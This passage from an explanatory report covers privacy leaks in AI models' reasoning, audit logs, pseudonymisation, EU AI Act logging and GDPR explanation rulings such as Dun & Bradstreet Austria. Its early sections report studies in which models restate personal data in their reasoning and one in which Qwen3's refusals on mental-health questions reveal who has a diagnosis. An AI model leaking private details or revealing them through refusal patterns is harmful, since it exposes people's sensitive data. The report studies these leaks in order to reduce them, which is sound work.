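Researchers disagree about whether instructions can prevent these leaks. Otroshi Shahreza found that telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, compared detailed instructions with extra training on 350 examples of discreet reasoning, using five open models. Both methods substantially reduced the leaks. Instructions worked best on the most capable models, while weaker models needed the training. Das and colleagues' prompt lists many kinds of personal data and forbids even restating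 them, which may explain why it worked better than a single added sentence.

Training can also help without any examples about privacy. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six small models to follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using bullet points or the voice of Albert Einstein. They applied one set of adjustments while the model reasoned and another while it answered, then tested whether the models obeyed privacy instructions. On a test involving password-protected secrets, the largest Qwen model's privacy score rose from 41 to 93 out of 100, the biggest gain in the study, but the smallest model's score fell from 42 to 23.

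The training made the models worse at mathematics. The largest Qwen model solved 45 percent of the problems before training and 28 percent afterwards. Puerto and colleagues attribute this to a general conflict between reasoning well and following instructions about how to reason, but suggest that a larger training programme might reduce the loss.

Green and colleagues instead edited the reasoning, using a program that replaced personal details with placeholders after the model finished reasoning and before it wrote its answer. Across eight models, the privacy of the answers improved by an average of 3 percentage points, but the models' usefulness fell by 8 because they had been relying on the removed details.

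### Why a formal record is easier to filter

A finding from Automated Reasoning checks has a fixed set of fields, so a developer can write a program that keeps the verdict, deletes the scenarios and rule identifiers, and passes on only the variables on an approved list. The program doesn't have to understand the text, and the deletions can't change the verdict because the solver has already produced it. The exception is the untranslated text, which may contain anything the customer or chatbot wrote, but the developer can delete that field entirely.

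Free text has no such fields. A filter can look for the word "methotrexate", but a model might instead write that Ann has taken her tablets since her joints began to swell, which points to both a drug and a disease. A filter can also miss terms that a model has translated. Otroshi Shahreza found that most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated French, German or Italian records while reasoning. The sensitive statement may also be something the model inferred, not something in the prompt. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested four models on 1,000 tasks and found cases in which a model reached a sensitive conclusion in its reasoning but left it out of its answer.

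Ahrend and colleagues compared several automatic filters, giving more weight to mistakes on riskier data such as credit card numbers, and found that no filter was best for all six models they tested. A filter that used the language model Claude Opus had an F1 score above .99 on text from two of the models, but only .26 on text from DeepSeek-R1. GLiNER2, a smaller program that recognises names and similar items, was more consistent, with an average of .84 and a minimum of .62.

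*Beyond Refusal* (Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues, 2026) studied answers whose meaning was sensitive, such as those revealing religious beliefs, making damaging claims about people or stating dangerous falsehoods, rather than answers containing recognisable items such as phone numbers. Two existing safety classifiers detected this content poorly, with average F1 scores of .01 and .17. The paper also tested a method in which one model criticised each answer and another rewrote it. Across 13 models, this reduced the share of answers with sensitive content from 78 to 51 percent and lowered the answers' quality by about 10 percent. Most of the reduction came from a safety instruction in the first prompt, which lowered the share to 55 percent before any rewriting.

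Even a perfect filter wouldn't prevent every inference. In one of Otroshi Shahreza's tests, Qwen3 32B refused a question about mental health for 75 percent of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25 percent of those without one. A refusal tripled the odds of a diagnosis, even for a reader who never saw the model's reasoning. The naive censor for ontologies had the same flaw. A formal verdict can also leak this way, as the loan search shows. But a developer who has the rules can calculate which facts a verdict depends on, while a model's written reasoning provides no reliable way to do this.

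### Secret and published safety rules

Companies also have to decide whether to publish the rules meant to keep their AI systems safe. The case for secrecy is strongest for rules with exact limits. A dishonest employee who knows that refunds below $500 need no further approval can repeatedly claim $499. There is a similar case for hiding the tool list from agents, since an agent is less likely to try to use a tool it has no information about.

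Keeping a rule secret also means that users can't tell whether a refusal is intended or a fault, and outsiders can't point out that the rule is unfair or leaves a gap. The rule may not stay secret anyway, if users can work out the limit from the system's answers to 20 questions. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests designing rules that still work once people know them. For example, a shop could limit total refunds per employee, so that many small claims would not succeed.

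AWS chose Cedar partly so that auditors and compliance officers could read its customers' rules, but the agent sees only the permitted tools and a short error message.

Anthropic has published much of the guidance for its models. In January 2026 it released a new constitution for its general-access Claude models, and it also uses the document in training. While an earlier version listed separate principles, the new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. If aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize safety, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight.

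Publishing a document of this kind is less risky than publishing a refund rule. Someone who reads that a model should support human oversight doesn't learn a number to stay just below, and critics can compare the model's behaviour with the stated aim. A company can therefore publish its principles and reasons while keeping its detection limits secret. A lender could do the same by telling customers which factors matter and showing the exact fraud limits only to its auditors.

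## Audit logs as a store of personal data and rules

A company that gives its auditors fuller explanations than it gives its customers has to store them, usually in an audit log. Unlike a single explanation, the log holds many traces, is kept for months or years, and may be open to managers, software vendors and investigators.

Most of the protections described so far control only what the person asking sees. The clinic can show its receptionist a fixed sentence about "a condition on file" and still write the full trace to its log. Some protections need a log, such as the censor that records its earlier replies to each user. When AWS added explanations to refusals from its S3 storage service in 2024, it put the same details in its CloudTrail logs: the policy type, the reason for the denial and the requester's identity.

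Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* that a physician, a patient and a hospital administrator need different explanations of the same result. They also recommend that a system store, or have access to, the parts of its explanations, the knowledge behind them and a model of what the user understands. This would help the system adapt to each reader, but anyone with access to the whole store could read material tailored for someone else.

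### One entry in the clinic's log

The clinic's log might record Ann's refusal like this:

```
entry:     48213
time:      2026-03-09 10:42:17
user:      j.moreau, reception
patient:   4071938265
request:   live vaccine
answer:    refused
trace:     R2: if a person is immunosuppressed,
               that person gets no live vaccine
           R3: if a person takes an immunosuppressant drug,
               that person is immunosuppressed
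           F1: 4071938265 takes methotrexate
           F2: methotrexate is an immunosuppressant drug
rules:     version 14
previous:  9c1f...e07a
```

| Field | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|
| Entry | How many decisions the program has made |
| Time | When the clinic dealt with Ann's request, and when the receptionist was working |
| User | Which employee looked up Ann's record |
| Patient | Who Ann is, and which other entries concern her |
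| Request | What care she wanted |
| Answer | That she is pregnant or immunosuppressed |
| Trace | Her drug, a hint of her diagnosis, and the text of two rules |
| Rules | When the clinic changed its rules, if the reader compares entries |
| Previous | Nothing readable; it is a fingerprint of the log up to the preceding entry |

The log as a whole reveals more than its entries do separately. Sorting it by patient might show that the program allowed Ann a live vaccine in 2024 and refused her one in 2026, so she probably began treatment in between. Sorting by rule groups everyone refused under R2, which produces a list of immunosuppressed patients that the clinic may never have intended to compile. Sorting by user shows how fast each receptionist works.

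The log can also retain facts after they are removed from the knowledge base. If Ann stops taking methotrexate, her doctor removes F1, but entry 48213 still contains it.

### AIR and rules about the log itself

Some researchers have seen detailed logs as a way to protect privacy. A clinic can't always tell in advance whether a receptionist has a good reason to open a record, but it can check the log afterwards. In the late 2000s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a policy language for such checks called AIR (Accountability in RDF). RDF is a standard format for storing facts as triples, as knowledge graphs do.

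An AIR program takes a policy and a log of events, and checks whether each event complied with the policy. As it reasons, it records the rule and statements from which it derived each conclusion. It outputs this justification with the verdict, so an auditor can trace the verdict back to the log. Each rule has its own identifier, and its author can attach a plain English description for the explanation.

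Suppose the clinic's policy allows receptionists to open a patient's record only on a day when that patient has contacted the clinic. If J. Moreau opened Ann's record on a Sunday and Ann had not contacted the clinic that day, the program would mark the access as non-compliant and cite the rule, the access and the lack of contact. An auditor could check this without reading the rest of the log.

The justification still copies facts from the log into a new document. If it cites all of entry 48213, a manager who investigates Moreau's conduct also learns about Ann's methotrexate. AIR lets a policy's author hide selected rules from the explanation, which helps protect secret rules. But as the clinic's traces showed, a reader who knows the policy can often infer a missing step from the remaining ones. It would be safer to record accesses and medical reasoning in separate logs, so that the program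 checking the receptionists never handles a diagnosis.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which include programs that assess people's creditworthiness, as well as some medical devices. According to *Article 12*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation.

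Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't mention traces, facts or rules, so a lender has to decide how much of its system's reasoning to record.

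AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has published a non-binding guide to these duties. It says records may contain a system's inputs, predictions and errors, and warns that they may include sensitive information. Its principles require companies to keep records complete and free of unauthorised changes, but also to delete them securely after an appropriate period.

Article 19 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put their name on it, to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the matching duty for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance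 keep the logs with the documents those rules already require. Authorities can also obtain logs from a provider through a reasoned request under Article 21 (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the logging articles unchanged.

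| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many systems will remain exempt for longer. If a lender's program is on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The Commission may limit certain requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, for medical devices and some other products where existing product law protects people equally well.

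The Act may not cover simple rule-based programs. Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people, so the clinic's three rules might not count as an AI system. But the Act clearly covers some symbolic AI and expert systems, because the 2026 regulation lists both among the technologies that assessment bodies can apply to assess.

### A bank customer asks who looked at his data

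The people described in a log may want to read it too. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Pankki S* (2023) concerned J.M., who had been both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank. In 2014, he learned that other employees had looked at his customer data several times in November and December 2013. In May 2018, four days after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply, he asked the bank, which had by then dismissed him, who had looked at his data, exactly when and why.

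The bank refused to name the employees but explained their reason. J.M. had advised a customer who was owed money by someone with J.M.'s surname. The internal auditors had wanted to know whether J.M. was the debtor, which could have been a conflict of interest, and had concluded that there was none. This explanation itself leaked information about the customer to J.M., by then a former employee, who may well have been able to work out which client it described.

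Finland's Assistant Data Protection Supervisor rejected J.M.'s complaint, reasoning that the log data related to the employees and not to him. The court treated the log as a source of information about both. It ruled that customers have the right to know on what dates and for what purposes employees consulted their data, even if this happened before the GDPR applied. It added that log data show how often and how intensively people consulted a record, which helps the customer judge whether the stated purpose is true. The company may have to supply a copy of the relevant information from the log.

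The court treated the employees' names differently. The GDPR entitles people to know the "recipients" of their data, but the court held that employees who follow their employer's instructions are not recipients. A customer can learn their identities only if this is essential for exercising the customer's rights and the company takes the employees' rights into account. J.M. did not argue that the employees had acted without instructions. He doubted the bank's stated purpose, and the court pointed out that he could complain to the supervisory authority, which can demand the information from the bank.

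This division is sensible because the authority can check the names without giving them to a customer who may bear a grudge. It works less well if the authority accepts the company's account without checking it. A patient who suspects that a neighbour working at the clinic opened her record out of curiosity may have a stronger claim to the name, because the court's reasoning on recipients covers only employees acting under instructions.

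Under this ruling, Ann could ask the clinic for the date and purpose of entry 48213, and the clinic would normally withhold the name "j.moreau". But if the clinic also gave her the exact time, and only one receptionist works on Monday mornings, she could identify Moreau anyway. Giving only the date would reduce that risk.

The case also shows why people may want logs kept for years. J.M. asked for his information more than four years after the events. If the bank had deleted its records after six months, nobody could have checked its explanation against them.

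### DeepSeek's open database

Long retention increases the damage when a log becomes public. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz examined the internet-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password (Fortune, 2025).

The researchers had first listed about 30 of DeepSeek's subdomains, most of which looked harmless. They then checked for less common network ports and found two that led to the database. A web page let them type queries, and the command "SHOW TABLES" listed the database's tables. One table, "log_stream", held more than a million log entries. These exposed personal data in users' plain-text chats, and details of the system's design in directory structures and references to internal interfaces. They also included secret keys for DeepSeek's services.

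The log entries went back to 6 January 2025, but the database may have been open for a longer or shorter time. Wiz informed DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. Wiz says it ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there, and it does not report whether anyone else had found the database first.

One missing password exposed a million log entries, and no clever inference was needed to read them. The attacks on explanations described earlier recover a few facts or rules at a time. Wiz similarly concludes that the immediate dangers in AI often come from ordinary infrastructure. Restricting access to the log is therefore more urgent for the clinic than refining what each trace reveals.

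The database also allowed full control over its operations, according to Wiz. An intruder with that access might be able to change or delete entries as well as read them, so auditors need a way to detect changes.

### Chained hashes and the right to erasure

Hashes can reveal changes to a log, because altering a single character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint. If eᵢ is entry number i and H is the hash function, then

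hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where ‖ means that the program joins the two texts. The field "previous" in Ann's entry is h₄₈₂₁₂. If someone later changes "refused" to "allowed" in entry 48213, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who kept a copy of a later fingerprint will notice the mismatch. The copy has to be somewhere else, because an intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate the entire chain.

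The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in some cases, such as when a company no longer needs it. If the clinic deletes Ann's entry, the auditor can't recalculate h₄₈₂₁₃ and the chain appears broken. The clinic could delete only the text and keep the fingerprint, so that the auditor could still check the later entries. But the auditor couldn't tell whether the clinic had erased the text lawfully or to hide a mistake.

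The remaining fingerprint can also reveal what the clinic deleted. Someone who knows the time, the receptionist and the patient has only a few possible traces to try. They can hash each version of the entry together with h₄₈₂₁₂ and see which one produces h₄₈₂₁₃.

The law doesn't fully settle how long the clinic must keep the entry. The AI Act's six-month minimum is subject to data-protection law, but the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for processing that the law requires. If the Act applied to the clinic, the clinic could probably refuse to erase the entry during the first six months. After that, it would need another reason to keep it.

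### Deleting the key instead of the entry

One solution is to encrypt each patient's entries with a separate key and calculate the chain from the encrypted text:

1. The program encrypts entry 48213 with Ann's key and writes the result to the log.
2. It hashes the encrypted entry together with the previous fingerprint.
3. If Ann is entitled to erasure, the clinic destroys her key and leaves the log as it is.

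The encrypted entry is now unreadable, but every fingerprint still matches. The auditor can confirm that nobody has removed or altered an entry, but cannot tell whether the program was right to refuse Ann the vaccine.

The clinic has to destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups, and find any decrypted entries staff have exported to a spreadsheet. It also has to decide what to leave unencrypted. If the log shows which key belongs to each entry, a reader can still count Ann's visits after her key is gone. If Ann's key also encrypts the receptionist's name, destroying it destroys the evidence of who opened her record, so the name needs a separate key. It is less certain whether destroying a key counts as erasure in law, because the encrypted text still exists and someone might break the encryption in future.

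The clinic could also keep F1 out of the log by storing a long random number next to F1 in the knowledge base and logging only a hash of the two together. An auditor who receives F1 and the random number can check that the program used this fact. Once the clinic deletes both, nobody can confirm a guess about the drug by hashing it, because the random number is missing. The log must also omit R2 and R3, because they would still point to an immunosuppressant.

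### Why hashing an identity number fails

Many auditors need to know only which entries belong to the same patient, not who the patient is, so the clinic might replace the patient number 4071938265 with its hash. An attacker can recover the number without reversing the hash function, by hashing all 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers and looking for a match. At a billion hashes a second, which a single modern graphics card can exceed, this takes ten seconds and identifies every patient in the log. If one of the digits is a check digit calculated from the others, there are only a billion numbers to try.

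Adding a random value, called a salt, to each number before hashing it forces the attacker to run a separate search for each patient. But if the log contains the salts, each search still takes only ten seconds.

A deliberately slow hash function helps more. If each hash takes a tenth of a second, trying all 10 billion numbers would take one processor core about 32 years, or 1,000 cores about 12 days. But an attacker who already has the numbers of the clinic's 1,000 patients needs to try only those, which takes less than two minutes.

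A keyed pseudonym avoids this weakness. The program hashes the identity number together with a long secret key, using a standard method such as HMAC. An attacker without the key can't test guesses, however short the list of patients. The clinic must store the key away from the log and give it to as few people as possible, because anyone who has both can repeat the ten-second search. For the same reason, the GDPR still treats such pseudonyms as personal data.

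Pseudonyms don't hide patterns in the log. A neighbour who saw Ann enter the clinic on 9 March at 10:40 could find the entry for 10:42 and use its pseudonym to find all her other entries. Changing the key every month would limit the neighbour to one month of entries, but an auditor would then need help from whoever keeps the old keys to follow a patient's treatment across the year.

### Keeping the rules out of the log

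The log can refer to rules by number and version, such as "R2, version 14", with their text kept in a separate store that has its own permissions. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use a similar arrangement. This separation lets one auditor investigate receptionists without seeing the rules and another review the rules without needing patients' names.

The second auditor has to be sure that the rule text in the store was in force at the time. A hash of each rule, kept in the log, would prove this, but rules can be as easy to guess as identity numbers. If a lender's rule reads "loans above T require a co-signer" and T has about a million possible values, an attacker who knows the wording can test every value against the hash in about a millisecond. Hashing the rule together with a secret random number prevents this, as it did for F1.

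Hiding a rule's text doesn't help much if the log contains the inputs and outcomes of many decisions. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose debt ratio is above a secret limit, and its log holds 50,000 applications. A reader can sort them by ratio and see that the program approved no one above about 0.35. Unlike the customer who searched for the co-signer limit, this reader doesn't have to ask any questions. To protect the limit, the lender would have to encrypt the ratios too, or restrict them to auditors who are allowed to know the rule.

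## The EU court's ruling on explaining a credit score

A lender may prefer to show its exact debt limit only to auditors, but in the European Union a refused applicant can have a legal right to an explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on 27 February 2025, addresses what that explanation must contain and who rules on a company's claim that part of it is secret.

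### A refused phone contract

A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her not creditworthy. CK complained to Austria's data-protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how the assessment worked. The company challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

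CK had received only a score and a statement that the company had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score suggested very good credit, the opposite of the assessment behind the refusal. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR, and the decision became final. Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, found that the company had done enough. CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which needed to determine exactly what the company had to disclose to her.

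That court appointed an expert, who set out a minimum:

- the personal data about CK behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

So that CK could check this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. CK would have received the complete scoring rule and information about other customers.

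The Vienna court referred six questions to the Court of Justice, mainly about what makes information "meaningful", whether the person must be able to verify it, and what happens if it contains trade secrets or other people's data.

### What counts as an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone and that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include cases where a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

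The court read the two articles together. People can't contest a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it, so Article 15 gives them a right to an explanation of how the system works and how it reached its result. The company must describe concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, even if its system is complex.

The provisional English text of the ruling requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their data the company used. Under the French text and the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must also let them understand how the company used the data. A bare list of inputs would satisfy only the provisional English wording.

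The court ruled that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. It also quoted official guidelines under which a company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. Instead, the court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

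This reasoning fits a complicated statistical model better than a short rule. A rule such as "We refuse anyone whose debt ratio exceeds 0.35" is easier to understand than most descriptions of it, so a lender that wanted to withhold it could hardly argue that disclosure would confuse people, and would have to argue that the rule is a secret.

### Three ways to explain one refusal

Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, describes a very simple credit score in which each applicant starts with 800 points and loses 25 for every late payment or credit inquiry. (A credit inquiry is a lender's request to see someone's credit file.) Suppose a lender adds a third factor, a loss of 50 points for anyone who has moved house in the past year, and accepts applicants with at least 700 points:

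score = 800 − 25 × (late payments) − 25 × (inquiries) − 50 × (1 if moved, otherwise 0).

Dana's file shows three late payments, one inquiry and a recent move. Her score is 800 − 75 − 25 − 50 = 650, so the lender refuses her. But one of the late payments and the inquiry belong to somebody else with the same name. Without these two errors, she would score exactly 700 and get the loan.

| Explanation | What Dana can contest | What it gives away |
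|---|---|---|
| "We considered late payments, credit inquiries and recent moves." | Both errors, and the use of her move, but she can't tell whether any of them mattered | The three factors |
| "With two fewer late payments, we would have accepted you." | The wrong late payment, but correcting it alone doesn't seem to be enough | One kind of change that would have been enough |
| The full rule, with her data | Both errors, the proof that they changed the outcome, and the weight given to her move | Every weight and the limit |

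The second explanation is true, but unlike the list, it gives Dana no reason to check the inquiry. The lender could have told her just as truthfully that it would have accepted her if she hadn't moved, but it might prefer to mention the late payments if it expected complaints about counting a move against her. Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, warn that companies can select examples that put their decisions in the best light, and that an outsider without access to the model can hardly detect this.

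The late-payment statement would probably fail the court's test on its own because it leaves out Dana's move and the inquiry, which also counted. The list fails too, at least under the French wording, because it doesn't show how the lender used the data. The lender could combine the two by listing all three factors and stating how a change in each would have affected the result.

For such a simple score, however, this combination reveals much of the rule. If the lender tells Dana that each late payment and each inquiry lowered her score by 25 points and the move lowered it by 50, she knows every weight. With her score and the limit, she could calculate the result for anyone else. One explanation is therefore enough to reconstruct a sum of three inputs, although Langenbucher and Bauer argue that explaining a single decision typically doesn't allow anyone to reconstruct the whole program. Their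 claim may hold for a model with hundreds of inputs. A less exact explanation would protect the weights for longer, though applicants could compare their explanations, as James and Brenda did with the advertiser's. The lender should also invent its alternative cases, since a real customer's record could identify that customer.

### Who decides what stays secret

Under Recital 63 in the GDPR's preamble, the right of access should not harm other people's rights, including trade secrets, but a company must not refuse all information for this reason. Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a provision, because the competing rights must be weighed case by case and a member state can't decide the result in advance.

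A company that believes an explanation would contain trade secrets or other people's data must now give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or the court. The authority or court weighs the interests involved and decides whether the applicant may see all, part or none of it. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, which gives the company some protection.

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible in the relevant trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Dana's lender might meet the second condition more easily than the others. If its chatbot answers unlimited hypothetical questions, anyone can find the limit by binary search, and an authority could reasonably question whether the lender had tried to keep it secret.

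The ruling leaves much of the balancing to national authorities. The Vienna court had asked which rights the applicant keeps if only a court sees the disputed material, and whether the company should give her other customers' data with their identities disguised. The Court of Justice did not set minimum rights for the applicant or rank the competing interests. One authority might let Dana see the weights but not the limit, and another might show her both. In either case, she would struggle to answer an argument based on material she hasn't seen.

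Langenbucher and Bauer also criticise the court's reasons for not requiring companies to disclose the formula. They argue that an applicant may not understand an algorithm, but an expert working for her could simplify it, audit it and help her sue. They propose a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, that would inspect models directly and produce standardised explanations. The court did not forbid companies to disclose a formula along with a clear explanation, so an authority could still order this in a particular case, but an applicant has no clear right to obtain the formula for her expert.

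### Guidance since the ruling

The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) is the Austrian data-protection authority that had first ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose more. On 11 March 2025, within two weeks of the ruling, it wrote to the trade association for financial service providers that the ruling set a high standard. It warned that a general description of the scoring method will probably not be enough, because the explanation has to address the individual's own case. Companies that invoke trade secrets may have to submit the material so that it can be weighed against the individual's rights, and those that break their duties of disclosure or cooperation risk fines.

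This guidance comes from one national authority and doesn't settle how detailed an explanation has to be. No later national judgment seems to have settled that for a secret scoring rule.

Another Austrian dispute suggests that even a list of factors can help someone challenge a credit score. The campaign group noyb has brought a class action over the scores of CRIF, a credit reference agency. noyb alleges that CRIF has no financial information on about 90 percent of the people in its database and scores them only by age, gender and addresses. noyb's page *CRIF case shows* describes a comparison of more than 28,000 scores from 2,400 participants with their actual finances. noyb is a party to the dispute, so its account needs independent confirmation. If it is correct, a person could mount a serious challenge after learning the names of the three factors, without seeing their weights.

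### A second right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, people can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The organisation that uses the system must give the explanation, and the system's provider must supply the information needed for it. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right.

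The new right in Article 86 matters most when a human makes the final decision. The GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and companies have argued about whether a score is a decision or just one factor in someone else's. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that both courts in CK's case treated the score as a decision. It doubts that credit agencies' business model could support adding human reviewers to avoid this classification. If a lender did add a reviewer, Article 86 could still entitle the applicant to an explanation.

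It is uncertain when people can first use Article 86 against a credit score. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The postponement that delayed the logging duties for credit scoring until December 2027 covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

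A lender can therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing creditworthiness. No court seems to have decided the point, so for now Dana would do better to rely on the GDPR, which also covers simple programs that may not count as AI. Pasquale adds that companies may invoke trade secrecy against the AI Act's requirements, as at least one European credit bureau has done against the GDPR's.

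### When people adapt to a published rule

Companies and governments also keep rules secret because people who know a rule can adapt to it. A factor that predicts repayment today may stop doing so once applicants know it counts. This is a stronger argument for secrecy than the need to keep rules from competitors, because publishing a rule could make decisions worse, including for honest applicants.

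The damage from adaptation depends on what people change. If an applicant learns that the limit is a debt ratio of 0.35 and pays off a loan, the applicant has become a safer borrower, which is good for the lender. If the applicant instead leaves a loan off the form, the ratio is false and the risk is unchanged. An applicant might also borrow from a brother for a week to clear a credit card before applying. The bank records would then be accurate, but they would no longer be a good measure of the applicant's risk.

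In Dana's case, late payments are hard to hide because other companies report them. A recent move is easier to hide because an applicant can give an old address. The lender therefore has the strongest case for keeping its use of recent moves secret, but this is also the factor Dana has most reason to question. The lender could avoid this conflict by checking addresses against a public register or by dropping the factor.

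There is good evidence that people sometimes manipulate scores once they know the formula. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Camacho and Conover studied the poverty score that Colombia used to decide who could receive social benefits. When local officials obtained the formula, the number of households just on the eligible side of the threshold jumped. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that officials altered scores to win votes. Insiders thus manipulated the scores, mainly by faking inputs, and hiding the formula only from the public would not have prevented this.

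A secret formula doesn't prevent manipulation either. In the United States, some companies sold people a place as an authorised user on a stranger's well-managed credit card, so that the card's good history would appear in the buyer's file. The sellers could do this without knowing the formula's exact weights, because they knew that a long record of punctual payments helps. Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO credit score, changed its scoring in response.

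Designers can also choose rules that work better once published. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran a field experiment in Kenya in which people could earn money by changing how they used their phones. When people knew the rules, those that took into account how hard each behaviour was to change performed better than ordinary decision rules. A lender could give more weight to facts that are hard to fake, though it might lose some accuracy if nobody would have manipulated the other factors.

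### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

The Dutch government used the adaptation argument to defend SyRI (System Risk Indication). The system combined data from several public bodies, on matters such as work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits, and flagged people for possible fraud investigation. The state refused to publish the risk model or its indicators, arguing that citizens could adjust their behaviour to them.

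This worry is reasonable for some indicators. If a system treats very low water use as a sign that a claimant doesn't live at the registered address, a claimant who knows this can leave a tap running. But if the system checks whether someone claims two benefits that can't legally be combined, people who read about the check learn only that they must obey the law.

On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the legislation was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify such a large intrusion. The legislation didn't require the state to tell people that the system had processed their data, and people couldn't trace how the system had reached a risk report about them. The government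 did not appeal.

The state had withheld the model from the judges as well as the public, so the court couldn't check the state's description of how SyRI worked or assess whether its use in poorer neighbourhoods led to discrimination. The risk that claimants will adapt their behaviour may justify hiding an indicator from them, but it doesn't justify hiding it from a court. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* avoids this problem in disputes over access to personal data, because the company must give the secret material to an independent body.

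### Where the law forbids an explanation

When a bank suspects money laundering, EU law prohibits it from giving the customer part of the explanation. Under Article 39 of the 2015 anti-money-laundering directive, a bank that reports a suspicious transaction may not tell the customer about the report, or that an analysis for money laundering is under way or may follow. A customer who was tipped off could move the money or destroy evidence before investigators acted.

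Unlike a trade secret, which protects a rule that applies to everyone, the ban protects a fact about one customer. A bank could publish the general signs of money laundering and still be unable to tell a customer that it had filed a report about them. The GDPR permits such exceptions if they are set out in legislation, are necessary and proportionate, and respect the essence of people's rights.

A bank can break the ban on revealing reports even by staying silent. If it explains every blocked transfer except those that led to a report, a missing explanation reveals the report, just as it revealed Ann's treatment to the receptionist. The bank would therefore have to withhold explanations from some customers it has not reported. Those customers may have a right to an explanation, and the ban provides no obvious reason to deny it.

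According to the directive's preamble, a customer who suspects a report can still ask the data-protection authority to check whether the bank processed their data lawfully. The authority can inspect the records without showing them to the customer, who has to trust its conclusion.

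## Proving that rules were followed without showing them

When a rule has to stay secret, the people it affects must usually trust someone who has seen it. Cryptography could reduce that need. An operator would publish a sealed version of its rules in advance, then prove for each decision that the sealed rules lead to that outcome. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) discusses how to hold computers accountable for decisions such as approving loans, granting visas and selecting taxpayers for audit. A related talk, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, presents a protocol for logs that anyone can check. The logs can show, for example, that an operator made all its decisions under the same policy. An article on LSE's blog calls this procedural regularity.

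### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

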